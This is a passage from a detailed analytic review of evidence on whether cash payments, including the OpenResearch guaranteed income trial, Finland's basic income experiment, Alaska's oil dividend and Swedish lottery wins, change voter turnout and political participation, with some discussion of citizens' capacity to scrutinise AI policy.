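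The money counted as a gift, so recipients paid no income tax on it, and they kept it whether or not they answered the researchers' surveys. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, estimate that recipients' other income fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the control group. Subtracting that and the $600 a year that the control group received leaves recipients about $9,600 a year ahead, still a large difference for people on low incomes.

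Sam Altman and OpenAI helped fund the study, so the AI industry helped pay for the best American evidence on how cash affects civic engagement. The funders are unlikely to have shaped the turnout result, because the researchers specified their measures before analyzing the data, the voting records came from official sources, and a finding of no effect on voting gives nobody a new reason to favor payments. Funders have more influence over which studies take place.

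The researchers planned to measure turnout in the 2022 primary elections and in the general election that November. By then recipients had been getting the money for about two years. Both groups were also answering regular surveys, some of which asked about politics, and being asked about voting might prompt some people to vote. To check whether taking part had changed anyone's behavior, the researchers kept the official records of another 5,266 eligible people who received no payments or surveys.

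*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that the payments had no effect on political participation. People with higher incomes vote more, and the trial was precise enough to rule out an increase in turnout as large as that pattern would predict. At least part of the link between income and voting must therefore come from other things that go with a higher income, such as more schooling or parents who voted.

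This is evidence against the resource model, at least for money. The trial could rule out the effect the model predicts, but not a smaller one.

### The Finnish experiment

Under a law passed for the experiment, Finland's government randomly selected 2,000 participants from about 175,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58, and those selected could not refuse. All were receiving the minimum unemployment benefit. They had either used up the more generous insurance for people who have recently worked, which lasts up to 400 working days, or had never qualified for it.

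The basic income of €560 a month was about 30% of the national median income. Hirvonen and colleagues note that recipients got two payments around January 1, 2017, because the state paid the ordinary benefit at the end of the month and the basic income at the beginning.

The compulsory draw avoids the main weakness of the American recruitment because it included people who would have ignored the letter. But the researchers could not find most of the recipients in the voting records, because Finland kept electronic records of who voted in only some polling districts. In April 2017, 59 of its 293 municipalities had complete records and another 116 had partial ones, which left 655 of the 2,000 recipients and 53,867 members of the control group. Turnout in the covered municipalities was close to the national figure, so the missing districts probably did not bias the comparison, but losing two-thirds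 of the recipients made it much less precise.

In the municipal elections of April 2017, 35.9% of the control group voted. Turnout among recipients was 2.9 percentage points higher, or about 19 extra voters among 655 people. The standard error was 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about six points. Hirvonen and colleagues report the result as significant at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual 5% standard.

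The average effect may not be significant even at the 10% level. Hirvonen and colleagues report a standard error of 1.6 points, but the ordinary formula for the difference between two shares, applied to 655 recipients and 53,867 controls, gives 1.9. With the larger figure, the interval would run from about −0.8 to 6.6 points, and the effect would miss the 10% level. Hirvonen and colleagues grouped people by municipality because they had records for only some municipalities. Grouping often produces larger standard errors, but here it produced a smaller one. They acknowledge that it may be unnecessary, since the government drew people individually.

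The stronger evidence concerns marginal voters. Hirvonen and colleagues expected a payment to have little effect on people who always or never vote, and more on people who are undecided about whether to vote. They used the control group to estimate how age, sex, schooling, income, occupation and place of residence predict voting, then predicted each participant's chance of voting. They split participants into the least likely quarter, the middle half and the most likely quarter, and treated the middle half as marginal voters. The table gives the difference between recipients and controls in each group, with the standard error in brackets.

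| Predicted chance of voting | Control turnout, 2017 | Effect, 2017 (points) | Control turnout, 2019 | Effect, 2019 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely quarter | 20.2% | −1.1 (3.3) | 37.6% | −4.2 (3.3) |
| Middle half | 34.9% | +6.5 (2.7) | 51.2% | +4.9 (2.2) |
| Most likely quarter | 54.0% | −1.0 (2.9) | 69.0% | −1.0 (2.6) |

The gain in the middle half was 6.5 points in the main analysis, and it remains when participants are grouped differently. It is 7.0 points when they are split into equal thirds, and 8.4 points with a prediction method that guards against reading too much into a few people's behavior. It is less certain that the effect was confined to marginal voters. In the main analysis, the effect on marginal voters was about 7.5 points larger than the effect on either other group, with a standard error of more than four points in one comparison and four in the other.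 Both differences fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level, but they were significant under the alternative prediction method.

The estimated 6.5-point gain among marginal voters could be accurate, but it also needs some caution. With so few people, the standard error is 2.7 points, so an estimate has to exceed about 5.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect were three points, a trial of this size would usually miss it, and any significant estimate would be too large.

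Hirvonen and colleagues calculate that the 6.5-point gain is about 24% of the 27-point gap in turnout between unemployed and employed people in the same districts. However, the gain applies to half the unemployed, while the gap covers all of them, and the average effect of 2.9 points would close about 11% of it. But the better studies of job loss find that it lowers voting by three points or less. The average effect in Finland, if real, is therefore about as large as the harm that unemployment itself seems to do to adult turnout.

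### The later Finnish elections

The first vote came about four months into the payments, so the 2017 result measures an early response. By then, recipients had received a letter, some money and perhaps relief from the employment office. They might have responded more as they came to rely on the money, or less as the novelty wore off, but the available voting records include no election near the end of the two years.

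The parliamentary election of April 2019 took place four months after the last payment. Among marginal voters, turnout was 4.9 percentage points higher for former recipients than for controls, a difference that was statistically significant at the 5% level. Among the people least likely to vote, turnout was 4.2 points lower for former recipients, but chance could easily explain this difference. The average gain, weighted by the size of the three groups, was a little over one point. The claim that the effect lasted therefore depends on marginal voters, and the evidence that the experiment raised turnout among recipients overall in 2019 is weak.

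In the municipal elections of June 2021, the gain among marginal voters was 3.3 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. Hirvonen and colleagues interpret the results of the three elections as a lasting effect that slowly diminishes. That is the natural interpretation, but the successive estimates are so close together, relative to their standard errors, that they also fit a constant effect of four or five points, or a smaller one that the 2017 estimate overstated by chance.

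The tighter job-search rules for the control group came in after the 2017 vote, so they could have distorted only the later comparisons.

Awareness of the experiment may also have affected turnout in all three votes. Recipients knew they were in an experiment that had attracted worldwide attention, while most of the control group probably did not know they were part of it. People who know that researchers are watching may behave more dutifully. Hirvonen and colleagues reply that this would have affected all recipients, not just marginal voters. The reply is partly convincing, but people who already vote cannot vote much more, and people who never vote may not respond to such a nudge. Awareness could therefore produce the same pattern as the payment.

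### How far the two trials disagree

Whether the two results conflict depends on how small an effect the American trial could have detected. Suppose that 40% of its control group voted. Before any adjustment, the standard error is then

√[0.4 × 0.6 × (1/1,000 + 1/2,000)] = √0.00036 ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. Even if exactly 40% of both groups had voted, the 95% interval would have run from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 3.7 points. The Finnish estimate of 2.9 points lies inside that range. If $1,000 a month really did raise turnout by three points, a trial with this standard error would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in three.

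The OpenResearch plan includes an adjustment that uses earlier information about participants to narrow the confidence interval. If the estimated effect were exactly zero, the standard error would have to fall to about 1.5 points to rule out a 2.9-point rise in turnout. For that, the earlier information would have to explain about 40% of the variation in turnout. Past voting is the best predictor of future voting, but many participants were in their twenties and had been eligible to vote in few elections, so the adjustment may not reduce the standard error that much.

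If the American estimate was zero with a standard error of 1.9 points, and the Finnish estimate was 2.9 points with the published standard error of 1.6, the difference between them is 2.9 points with a standard error of √(1.9² + 1.6²), or about 2.5. Two trials of the same effect would often differ by that much. The Finnish result among marginal voters is also consistent with the American estimate. If half the American participants were marginal voters and their turnout rose by 6.5 points while nobody else's changed, average turnout would rise by about 3.3 points, which is still inside the American interval before adjustment.

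The Finnish trial was no more precise than the American one, despite its much larger control group, because the size of the smaller group limits a trial's precision. In the standard error formula, 655 recipients and 53,867 controls count for almost exactly as much as the American trial's 1,000 recipients and 2,000 controls.

These results fit a true effect on turnout of one or two percentage points in both countries, or of three points in Finland and none in the United States. They do not fit a large effect in the United States, because the OpenResearch study would have detected it if guaranteed income had led many habitual nonvoters to vote.

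A trial would need about 8,400 recipients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 1.5-point effect on turnout, assuming 40% turnout and an unlimited supply of controls from official registers. Paying each recipient $1,000 a month for three years would cost roughly $300 million, more than 60% of the total paid out by all the American pilots since 2017 on Corinth and Mayhew's list. Because of this expense, researchers have also looked for places where many people received money for other reasons.

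### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has sent its residents a yearly check from its oil fund since 1982. The check arrives about a month before election day, and its size varies from year to year. In *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout*, James, Rivera and Smith (2025) used this variation to test whether larger checks increase turnout. They found that larger checks raised turnout most in elections for governor, where a 10% increase in the check (about $190) raised it by 1.4 percentage points. Young and poor residents accounted for most of the effect.

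The dividend's effect on turnout is too large to be an ordinary income effect. OpenResearch's recipients had $9,600 a year more than their controls, which at 1.4 points for each $190 would have raised their turnout by about 70 points. That did not happen, and could not have from a starting point of 40%. A bigger check shortly before an election must affect turnout in some way other than by relieving hardship. It may draw attention to state politics, since the size of the dividend is an issue in races for governor. Survey evidence from James and colleagues suggests that larger checks reduce apathy toward voting.

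The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the payments as well as a randomized trial would. Every eligible resident gets the same amount in a given year, so researchers rely heavily on comparing years, and Alaska has elected a governor only about ten times since the checks began. If the fund pays more in years that differ in other ways, such as a stronger economy or a closer race, the estimate will partly reflect those differences.

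Hannah Loeffler compared changes in turnout in Alaska and other states and found that Alaska's dividend raised turnout. Victor Araújo found a similar effect in Maricá, a Brazilian municipality that pays its poorer residents about $35 a month that they can spend only locally. Hirvonen and colleagues, who review both studies, point out that they compare whole states or towns. Something else may have changed in the same place at the same time, and the extra voters may not be the people who got the money.

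Still, three studies of two standing programs all found that public payments to a large community raised turnout. These studies deserve some weight in predicting how a universal basic income would affect voting, because OpenResearch's recipients were scattered among neighbors who got nothing.

### Casino payments to Cherokee families

The Eastern Cherokee pay casino profits to tribal members regardless of income, so the payments make the most difference to poor families. In *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, Randall Akee and his colleagues examined two generations of the same households to see whether the money changed how often they voted.

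The extra income had no detectable effect on whether parents voted, but it made the children of poorer families between 8 and 20 percentage points more likely to vote as adults. These effects are very large compared with those in other turnout research, though the wide range means their size is uncertain.

The result for parents agrees with the OpenResearch study. Adults with a settled habit of voting or not voting seem to keep it when their income rises. The recent trials could not have detected the result for children, because they lasted between one and three years and mostly followed the people who received the money. If a payment affects turnout by changing how a child grows up, the effect appears a decade or more later. Other studies of the same casino payments, cited in the OpenResearch plan, give some reason to expect this, since children in recipient families stayed in education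 longer, had better mental health and got on better with their parents.

The Cherokee study also has weaknesses as evidence about cash because the payments were not assigned at random. A casino brings jobs, visitors and tribal revenue as well as checks, and any of these could have changed what the children of poor families expected from public life. But a general change in the community should have affected parents too, and their turnout stayed the same. Together, the results suggest that guaranteed income might raise turnout more among displaced workers' children than among the workers themselves, though this depends on evidence from a single community.

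### Lottery winners in Sweden

Lottery prizes come closest to random assignment outside a trial, and the Swedish data are exceptionally large. In *Pocketbook Politics*, Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024) linked more than 400,000 players in four lotteries, with total winnings of about $1 billion, to Sweden's official voting rolls. They compared people who had the same chance of winning. In one lottery, they matched each large winner with up to 100 non-winners of the same age and sex who had bought the same number of tickets that month.

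Winning a large prize had no effect on whether people voted in Swedish or European parliamentary elections. As in the OpenResearch study, the estimates were close to zero and precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the ordinary link between income and turnout. Winning also did not make people more likely to stand for office. An extra $100,000 lowered the chance of a nomination by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

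The European elections are the more useful test because 91% of the sample voted in Swedish parliamentary elections, where turnout could hardly rise. Only 54% voted in the European elections, which is closer to the turnout of the unemployed Finns. Turnout in the European elections had plenty of room to rise, but it did not.

Some winners of one Swedish scratch-card lottery received between $1,400 and $7,000 every month for 10 to 50 years, so the usual objection that a windfall comes only once does not apply to them. These payments were more generous and far more secure than those in any guaranteed income trial. Brännlund and colleagues converted the monthly prizes into equivalent lump sums and analyzed them together with the other prizes, so the finding of no effect is an average over all kinds of prize.

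A more serious limitation is that the winners were not especially poor. They had slightly higher incomes than other Swedes of the same age and sex, and were somewhat more likely to have voted before. The method also assumes that each additional $100,000 has the same effect, so the largest prizes dominate the estimates. If a few thousand dollars helped someone who is behind on the rent to vote, but more money made no further difference, this kind of analysis would probably not detect the effect.

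In contrast to the Cherokee study, Brännlund and colleagues found no effect on adult turnout among Swedish children who were under 18 when a parent won the lottery. The two results are compatible if money in childhood matters mainly to poorer families, as the Cherokee study found. Sweden's welfare state is also more generous, so a parent's prize changes less about a child's life.

*Do the rich ditch politics?* (2025) similarly found no detectable effect of wealth on voting when it compared identical Swedish twins with different amounts of wealth, which removes the influence of genes and upbringing. Wealthier people did vote more overall. Wealth may even have reduced other kinds of civic participation.

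The main evidence for an income effect among poor people comes from northern Italy. *Making Unequal Democracy Work* (2021) tracked changes in individuals' incomes over time and found that a rise in income increased turnout modestly on average, with diminishing returns, but that the effect could be substantial among the poor. It also found that turnout fell among people facing economic insecurity, which widened the gap between rich and poor voters. Income changes often come with other changes, such as gaining or losing a job, so the study is weaker evidence than a lottery about the effect of cash alone. But it covers the people a guaranteed income is meant to reach, whom the Swedish lotteries largely miss.

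## Why the voting results differ: the money, its conditions and its source

Public payments seem to have raised adult turnout in Alaska, in Maricá and, less certainly, in Finland. Private money had no detectable effect on turnout in Illinois and Texas or among Swedish lottery winners, and casino payments had none among Eastern Cherokee parents. Chance may explain part of this contrast, but the payments also differed in size, the duties attached to them, who paid and which voters they reached, and any one or more of these differences could explain the results.

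### More money

In the resource model, voting depends on having the resources to do it. A voter has to find the time, learn something about the candidates and, in most of the United States, register beforehand. Money makes this easier, so a payment should raise turnout regardless of who sends it, and raise it most among the poorest.

The best evidence is against the idea that more money makes adults vote more within a few years. OpenResearch's recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group and did not vote detectably more. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* found no effect on Cherokee parents' voting, whether they had been poor or comfortable before the casino opened, although the same check was worth far more to a poor family.

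A weaker form of the model is consistent with these results. The full version includes skills and contact with people who recruit others into politics, and cash does not directly supply either. In interviews, almost all of OpenResearch's recipients said the money had not changed their political activity. Those who had become more active during the trial often credited other people. One had met a politically active friend while volunteering at a health clinic and started going to political events with the friend's circle. People are not reliable judges of why they change, but these accounts fit the idea that money is the least important of the resources.

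Alaska offers the strongest evidence that money raises turnout. Loeffler (2022), in *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, compared the state with the rest of the country from 1978 to 2000. The first dividend, $1,000, arrived a month before the November 1982 election, when turnout rose 8.3 percentage points more in Alaska than elsewhere. The gain was largest among people with little schooling, as the resource model predicts.

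The size of the effect is quite uncertain. When Loeffler added further controls for differences between states, the estimate for 1982 more than doubled, to 18 points. With survey data on individuals and the same kind of controls, the estimate for the whole period fell to 0.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. An oil boom that brought new residents to Alaska in the early 1980s could also have affected the result. People with little schooling also vote less to begin with, so any influence has more room to raise their turnout. Loeffler concludes that both the money and its meaning probably mattered, but could not separate their effects.

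### Fewer conditions

The interpretive explanation is that people learn what to expect from government through the way they get a benefit. Joe Soss's *Lessons of welfare* (1999) argued that welfare clients treat the office they deal with as evidence of how government works, so someone who finds that complaining to a caseworker achieves nothing will expect the same from a member of Congress. Soss compared people on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main American cash program for poor families until 1996, with people on disability insurance. According to Hirvonen and colleagues, the welfare clients had more internal efficacy (confidence that they could cope with politics) than other citizens, because they took pride in having worked out a difficult system. However, they had less external efficacy (belief that anyone in politics would listen), and they voted less.

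Soss interviewed a small number of people, and those who end up on welfare may differ from others in ways that also keep them from voting. In *From Policy to Polity*, Bruch, Ferree and Soss (2009) tried to address both problems with a survey of 7,529 parents of young children in large American cities, which recorded things that political surveys usually leave out, such as drug use, criminal convictions and having the electricity cut off. After adjusting for these, they found that parents on Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which replaced Aid to Families with Dependent Children in 1996, had 13% lower odds of having voted in November 2000. Parents in public housing, where officials mostly apply fixed rules and have little say over tenants' conduct, voted about as much as similar parents outside it. Parents with a child in Head Start, a preschool program that gives parents seats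 on local councils, were more likely to take part in community groups.

States run TANF under their own rules, so Bruch and colleagues could compare versions of the same program. They scored each state from 0 to 5 for work requirements stricter than the federal ones, shorter time limits and harsher sanctions, and counted a score of 3 or more as strict. In strict states, parents on TANF had 22% lower odds of voting than parents who were not. In lenient states their odds were 5% lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. If half of similar parents off welfare voted, about 44% of parents on strict programs and 49% of those on lenient ones would vote.

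Bruch and colleagues call these results unequivocal, but they compared each group only with parents off welfare. Judging by their standard errors, the difference in voting between strict and lenient states could be due to chance. The difference in participation in church groups, unions and community organizations is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance. Some parents may also have gone onto welfare only after the 2000 election, in which case the program could not have affected whether they voted.

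Lawrence Mead, a political scientist who favors directive welfare, argued the opposite, that poverty often comes with disorder that makes civic duties hard to meet, and that enforcing work restores the order that citizenship needs. Dave, Corman and Reichman (2016), in *Effects of Welfare Reform on Women's Voting Participation*, found evidence that seems to support this. They used national surveys from 1990 to 2004, a period when states introduced work requirements and time limits at different times. They compared unmarried mothers with a high school education or less, the group most likely to need welfare, with similar women who had no children or were married. The reforms raised the mothers' chance of voting by about four percentage points, mostly in presidential elections, and by more in states with stronger work incentives.

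The two findings can be reconciled because they cover different groups. Bruch and colleagues measured people who were on welfare, while Dave and colleagues measured everyone at risk of needing it, including women who left the rolls or never joined them. The number of families on TANF halved between 1997 and 2001 as many mothers found jobs, and the gain in voting appears to have come through employment, education and income. Strict rules could therefore have pushed some women into work, where they voted more, while discouraging those who stayed on the program. Soss's argument would also explain some of the gain, since women who left welfare also left the office where they had learned that they were powerless. For displaced workers, a similar gain in voting would depend on jobs being available.

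In Britain, Sara Watson followed claimants over time as governments attached more work conditions to their benefits. Overall, the conditions reduced voting and other participation, political interest and efficacy. Lone parents on a means-tested payment withdrew from politics, but people on a disability benefit earned through contributions mostly became more engaged. In Norway, where officials describe the conditions as help and sanction people lightly, *Welfare conditionality and democratic citizenship in Norway* (2021) used differences between localities to estimate the effects on political interest and trust. The effects were mostly negative for both claimants and their relatives, but they shrank and eventually turned positive as the conditions became more extensive. Conditions therefore do not always cause harm. The harm is clearest for poor people under threat of sanctions, and an unconditional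 payment removes that threat.

### Finnish recipients with and without work

The Finnish experiment can help separate the effects of money and conditions on turnout. No recipient had to look for work to keep the €560 a month, but only those who found a job received more money than they would have without the experiment. If the extra money raises turnout, the gain should appear among people who found work, whereas if dropping the job-search requirement raises it, the gain should also appear among the unemployed.

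Hirvonen and colleagues found an increase in voting only among the unemployed. Among people who were out of work for more than nine months of 2017, recipients were 5.4 percentage points more likely to vote than controls. Among people who had a job for more than nine months, recipients were 2.3 points less likely to vote, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

That is suggestive evidence for the interpretive explanation, but it is far from proof. Chance could also explain the gap between the two groups. The gap is 7.7 points with a standard error of 5.8, so the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 19. If recipients were spread evenly across the sample, only about 100 of them were in the group with jobs.

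The comparison also groups people by whether they stayed unemployed after the payments began, which the payments themselves could have affected. Recipients who stayed unemployed may therefore differ from controls who did, even though the two full groups started out alike. For example, if the payment allowed some politically active people to turn down a bad job and keep looking, the unemployed recipients would include more habitual voters than the unemployed controls. Their turnout would then be higher even if the payment had changed nobody's voting. Hirvonen and colleagues reply that the payment had no effect on employment in 2017. That makes the problem less likely, but the average effect could be zero even if the payment led some people to take jobs and others to stay out of work.

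The experiment was also a weak test of whether money affects voting. By the April election, someone with a job had received at most about €2,200 from it, and some low earners kept little of that because their other benefits shrank. Unemployed people's income was not entirely constant either, since they received a double payment around New Year, which may have mattered to households with no savings.

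Recipients' dealings with the employment office changed little. Many claimed supplements that still required a job search. In the first year, 65% of them drew up an employment plan with a caseworker, compared with 70% of the control group, and they spent an average of 97 days in job programs, compared with 110. These small differences make it unlikely that recipients voted more because they had more free time. The office did not know who was in the experiment and issued sanction notices to 10% of recipients, but recipients had gained the security of knowing that a sanction could no longer cost them their €560 basic income. The experiment cannot settle whether that security was a resource or a lesson about government, which is partly a matter of definition.

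### Who gets the credit

Traceability is how easily people can connect a change in their lives with something government did. If traceability drives the political response, the same $1,000 should affect voting when the state sends it but have little effect when a charity does. The OpenResearch team favors this explanation for why its results differ from earlier ones. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* distinguishes the trial's gifts from government transfers and taxable income, and the team suggests that previous studies may have measured people's reactions to government rather than to a higher income.

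The studies line up fairly well by payer.

| Payment | Payer | More money? | Fewer duties? | Adult turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch study | Non-profits | Yes | No | No detectable effect |
| Swedish lotteries | Lotteries | Yes | No | No detectable effect |
| Cherokee payments, parents | The tribe | Yes | No | No detectable effect |
| Finland, stayed unemployed | The state | Hardly | Yes | Up 5.4 points |
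| Finland, found work | The state | Yes | Yes | No detectable effect |
| Alaska's dividend | The state | Yes | No | Up, by disputed amounts |
| Maricá | The municipality | Yes | No | Up about 3 points |

The Cherokee result fits too, because although the tribe governs its own members, its payments give them no reason to credit or blame the officials on an American ballot. Maricá's program, where Araújo found the three-point rise, is clearly the town's own policy. Loeffler cites research finding that a higher minimum wage raised turnout among affected workers by 2.5 points. Their employers paid the extra money, but legislators had visibly ordered it.

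There are few cases, though, and they differ in several ways at once. The payments in Alaska and Maricá also reached whole communities, so neighbors could talk about them, while OpenResearch's recipients were scattered. Neither program had a planned end date, so people had a lasting benefit to defend. American research found that Social Security, the public pension, raises political participation most among its poorer recipients, partly because organizations mobilize them to protect the benefit. A trial with a known end date creates no such organizations. Loeffler doubts that Alaskans voted to protect their dividend, since the fund behind it had constitutional backing, but the size of the check has since become an issue in races for governor.

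Some evidence also goes against traceability. Loeffler describes a study of an earlier Alaskan payment to long-term elderly residents, in which people admitted to the program before the 1976 election were less likely to vote. The sample was small, but the state clearly paid the money. When the US government expanded Medicaid, its health insurance for people on low incomes, turnout rose and then fell back. Hirvonen and colleagues think party campaigns and registration drives caused the rise. If so, a visible public benefit may affect voting mainly when parties fight over it. All the major Finnish parties supported Finland's experiment, and the first election during it was for municipal councils, which had no part in the payments, so gratitude to a particular politician is unlikely to explain the Finnish gain.

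It can also be unclear to voters who deserves credit for a benefit when a government pays a company to deliver it. Gingrich and Watson argue in *Privatizing Participation?* that voters can still hold a government to account for privatized services, but only if they have a real political alternative.

### Voters near the threshold

The results may also differ because the payments reached different people. The threshold model, which political scientists developed to explain campaigns that urge people to vote, assumes that each person votes when their inclination to do so passes a certain level. A small push changes the behavior only of people just below that level, because those far below it still don't vote and those above it were going to vote anyway.

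Hirvonen and colleagues use the model to explain why only marginal voters responded in Finland, but it needs further assumptions to produce that pattern. In the 2017 election, turnout in the control group was 20% in the quarter least likely to vote, 35% in the middle half and 54% in the quarter most likely to vote. If inclinations within each group follow a bell curve and the payment pushed everyone equally, a push that raised turnout by 6.5 points in the middle half would have raised it by about five points in the least likely quarter and almost seven in the most likely. Barely half of the most likely quarter votes, so many of its members are near the threshold. Yet turnout in both outer groups fell by about a point.

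The model fits better if the payment gave likely voters a weaker push to vote, and survey answers suggest that it did. Near the end of the experiment, interviewers asked people whether they had been able to influence social issues, a rough measure of internal efficacy. The payment raised scores on this question by about 0.26 standard deviations among both marginal and unlikely voters, and by less than half as much among likely voters.

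Among unlikely voters who received the payment, sense of influence and trust in parliament rose to about the levels of marginal voters who had not received it. If these attitudes decided who votes, turnout among unlikely voters should have risen from 20% toward 35%, but it did not change. Other obstacles, perhaps little schooling or no habit of voting, must have kept them at home. This comparison is rough because only a minority of people answered the survey, but it suggests that attitudes can improve without any change in behavior.

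Differences in how close people already were to voting could also explain part of the gap between the trials. Finland registers voters automatically, but many Americans have to register themselves, so the same push may not be enough to get an unregistered American to vote. Bruch and colleagues found that each additional rule making registration easier, such as allowing it by mail, was associated with about 21% higher odds of voting among the low-income parents they studied. This was a larger difference than they found for welfare receipt.

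### What to build and what to test

A government that wanted a payment to increase voting should probably begin by removing the threat of sanctions. This change has the most evidence behind it, from the Finnish experiment and from studies of existing welfare programs, although none of it is conclusive. The government should also make clear that the payment is public policy, and make registration automatic. A larger check matters less for adults, at least over a few years, though the Cherokee results suggest that the amount may matter for poor families with children. Hirvonen and colleagues point out that easing the pressure on unemployed people might cost much less than continuing to pay them after they find work.

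No trial so far has varied these features one at a time. Such a trial would pay the same sum to four randomly chosen groups and nothing to a fifth. A government agency would pay two of the groups and a private body the other two. In each pair, one group would have to prove they were looking for work and the other would have no duties. If only the money matters, all four paid groups should vote more than the fifth, by about the same amount. If duties discourage people, the two groups without duties should vote more than the two with them. If it matters who gets credit for the money, the two groups paid by the government should vote more than the two paid privately. Under the interpretive explanation, duties should also do more harm when a government imposes them, since people learn little about the state from a charity's rules. Official records of past voting would show whether the gains came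 from marginal voters.

Such a trial would need about 2,100 people in each paid group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point effect of duties, or of the payer, on turnout, if turnout were near 40%. Testing whether duties reduce turnout by three points more when a government pays would take about four times as many people. At $1,000 a month per person, even the smaller trial would cost about $100 million for a year.

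Testing the effect of duties alone would cost much less, because governments already pay unemployment benefits and would only need to vary the rules. Finland budgeted €20 million for its experiment, but the net cost was €5.5 million, since most of the money would have gone to the same people anyway.

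## Political attention, knowledge and action between elections

Companies release AI systems and agencies write rules about them, usually when no election is near. Anyone who wants to hold them to account has to follow the news, understand some of it and put pressure on somebody. The OpenResearch study has the best measures of whether cash helps people do this, and it found that $1,000 a month had no detectable effect on those measures. Unemployed Finns who received a basic income felt more able to influence society, but nobody recorded whether they acted on this.

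### What the OpenResearch researchers asked

The study's plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, gives the wording of each question. For each of eight political acts, participants could answer that they had done it in the past year, had done it longer ago, had not done it but might, or would never do it. The researchers adapted most of the questions on participation, knowledge and efficacy from two long-running American surveys. None of these questions mentions a company or a technology, so at best they measure a general capacity for scrutiny.

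| Question | What a rise could show about scrutiny of AI | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed a petition | Willingness to back a public demand | Whether the person understood the demand |
| Went to a demonstration | Readiness to give up time and be seen | What the protest was about |
| Went to a political meeting or rally | Time spent on politics | The difference between a candidate's rally and a meeting about new rules |
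| Contacted a politician | Use of a direct channel to someone who can regulate companies | The subject, which may be a pothole |
| Contacted the media | Bringing a problem to people who can publicize it | Small changes, because few people do it |
| Posted political views online | Willingness to criticize in public | Whether anyone learned anything from the post |
| Gave money to a political cause | Support for groups that can hire experts | Attention, since people with more cash may simply give more |
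| Tried to persuade others how to vote | Influence on other voters | Pressure on officials between elections |
| Named the offices of the German chancellor and John Roberts | General awareness of public life | Any knowledge of AI |
| Rated own attention to national political news | The chance of hearing about a bill on AI | Local, business and technology news |
| Agreed that people like them have no say, or that officials don't care what they think | Whether the person expects officials to respond | Whether they expect a company to respond |
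| Agreed that politics can seem too complicated to understand | Confidence in understanding government | Confidence in understanding AI |

Contacting a politician is probably the most useful item. Lucy Page, an economist, cites a 2018 survey in which 23% of Americans said they had done so in the past year, and several studies in which such contact changed how legislators behaved.

The scoring loses some detail. The researchers planned to count each of the eight acts as one if the participant had done it in the past year and zero otherwise, then average them. Someone who signs a single petition scores one-eighth, the same as someone who speaks at every council meeting for a year but does none of the other seven things. A person who moves from "would never" to "might" on an act scores zero for it both times, although officials have some reason to worry about people who might protest.

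An average can also hide large changes in a few people's activity. Suppose the payments turned five of the 1,000 recipients into persistent campaigners, each going from none of the eight acts to six. The recipients' average score would rise by 0.004. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval would extend about 0.015 either side of the estimate, four times the rise.

### Participation, knowledge and news use

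*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no effects on political participation or engagement. David Broockman, a political scientist on the team, told the broadcaster Chris Hayes that the payments also did not change how much recipients knew about politics or how much political news they said they followed. OpenResearch lists a few exceptions to the general lack of political effects, such as slightly warmer feelings toward the state governor, but greater efficacy is not one of them.

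Recipients worked a little less, so they had more free time as well as more money. In posts about the study in December 2024, Broockman pointed out that resource theories would therefore have predicted big increases in participation. As with turnout, the result is evidence against a big increase but much weaker evidence against a small one. If 23% of the control group had contacted a politician in the past year, the comparison would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The confidence interval would extend more than three points either way, so the trial could easily miss a rise from 23% to 25%. Averaging the eight acts makes it easier to detect a small increase in all of them, but not an increase in only one.

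The knowledge result is harder to interpret. The two questions would detect a broad increase in interest in public affairs, and the trial found no sign of one, but they could not detect that a recipient had spent a year learning about one local issue. Someone could read every technical report on AI without knowing who John Roberts is, or answer both questions correctly while knowing nothing about AI.

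Political knowledge also seems to depend on the election calendar. In a separate study of 27 congressional districts in 2024, Broockman and colleagues found that primary voters correctly identified 22% of candidates' positions, while general-election voters identified 40% by election day. Voters were three times as likely to learn positions typical of a candidate's party as unusual ones. That is a problem for scrutiny of AI, where the parties' positions are less familiar than on health care. In the same study, however, voters who learned of a group's endorsement were about 15 points more likely to vote for the endorsed candidate. Much of the public may therefore rely on organizations to follow an issue for them, and paying individuals does not directly strengthen those organizations.

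### Reasons for keeping out of politics

OpenResearch interviewed 156 participants from both groups about every six months. Almost all recipients said the cash had not changed their political activity. Participants who had become less involved during the study often said politics had become too stressful. One had worried about politics a good deal in college but now cared more about conversations with their children and people in their community. Politically active participants tended to describe local activity more than national activity.

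These interviews are better than the survey at showing why people act, but they could still have missed a rare recipient who became a persistent campaigner. If one recipient in 200 had done so, 156 interviews would have had only a 54% chance of including such a person, even if every interviewee had been a recipient.

Participants who avoided politics gave four main reasons: they found political life hostile, they were disillusioned with politics, they lacked the mental room for it, or they knew too little about it and lacked the time, energy or social ties to learn more. Recipients and controls gave similar reasons, which suggests that $1,000 a month did not remove any of these obstacles for most people. Money could plausibly help with some of these obstacles more than others.

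Money seems least likely to help people who avoid politics because of its hostility, since a larger payment would not make online arguments less unpleasant. One recipient described "too much anger, and rage, and hostility" and had decided that personal peace mattered more.

Cash should relieve a lack of mental room more directly than it relieves other obstacles to civic engagement, since people who worry less about rent can think about other things. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues found in *Does Income Affect Health?* that the payments reduced stress substantially in the first year, but that by the second year any improvement in mental health was at most very small. Elizabeth Rhodes, the study's research director, told Hayes that recipients could better cover unexpected expenses but also had more of them, partly because they had bought cars or moved into homes of their own. In Finland, recipients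 still reported less stress than controls near the end of the two-year trial, by 0.22 standard deviations. Removing the threat of sanctions may free people's attention for longer than extra money does, though the two trials differ in many other ways.

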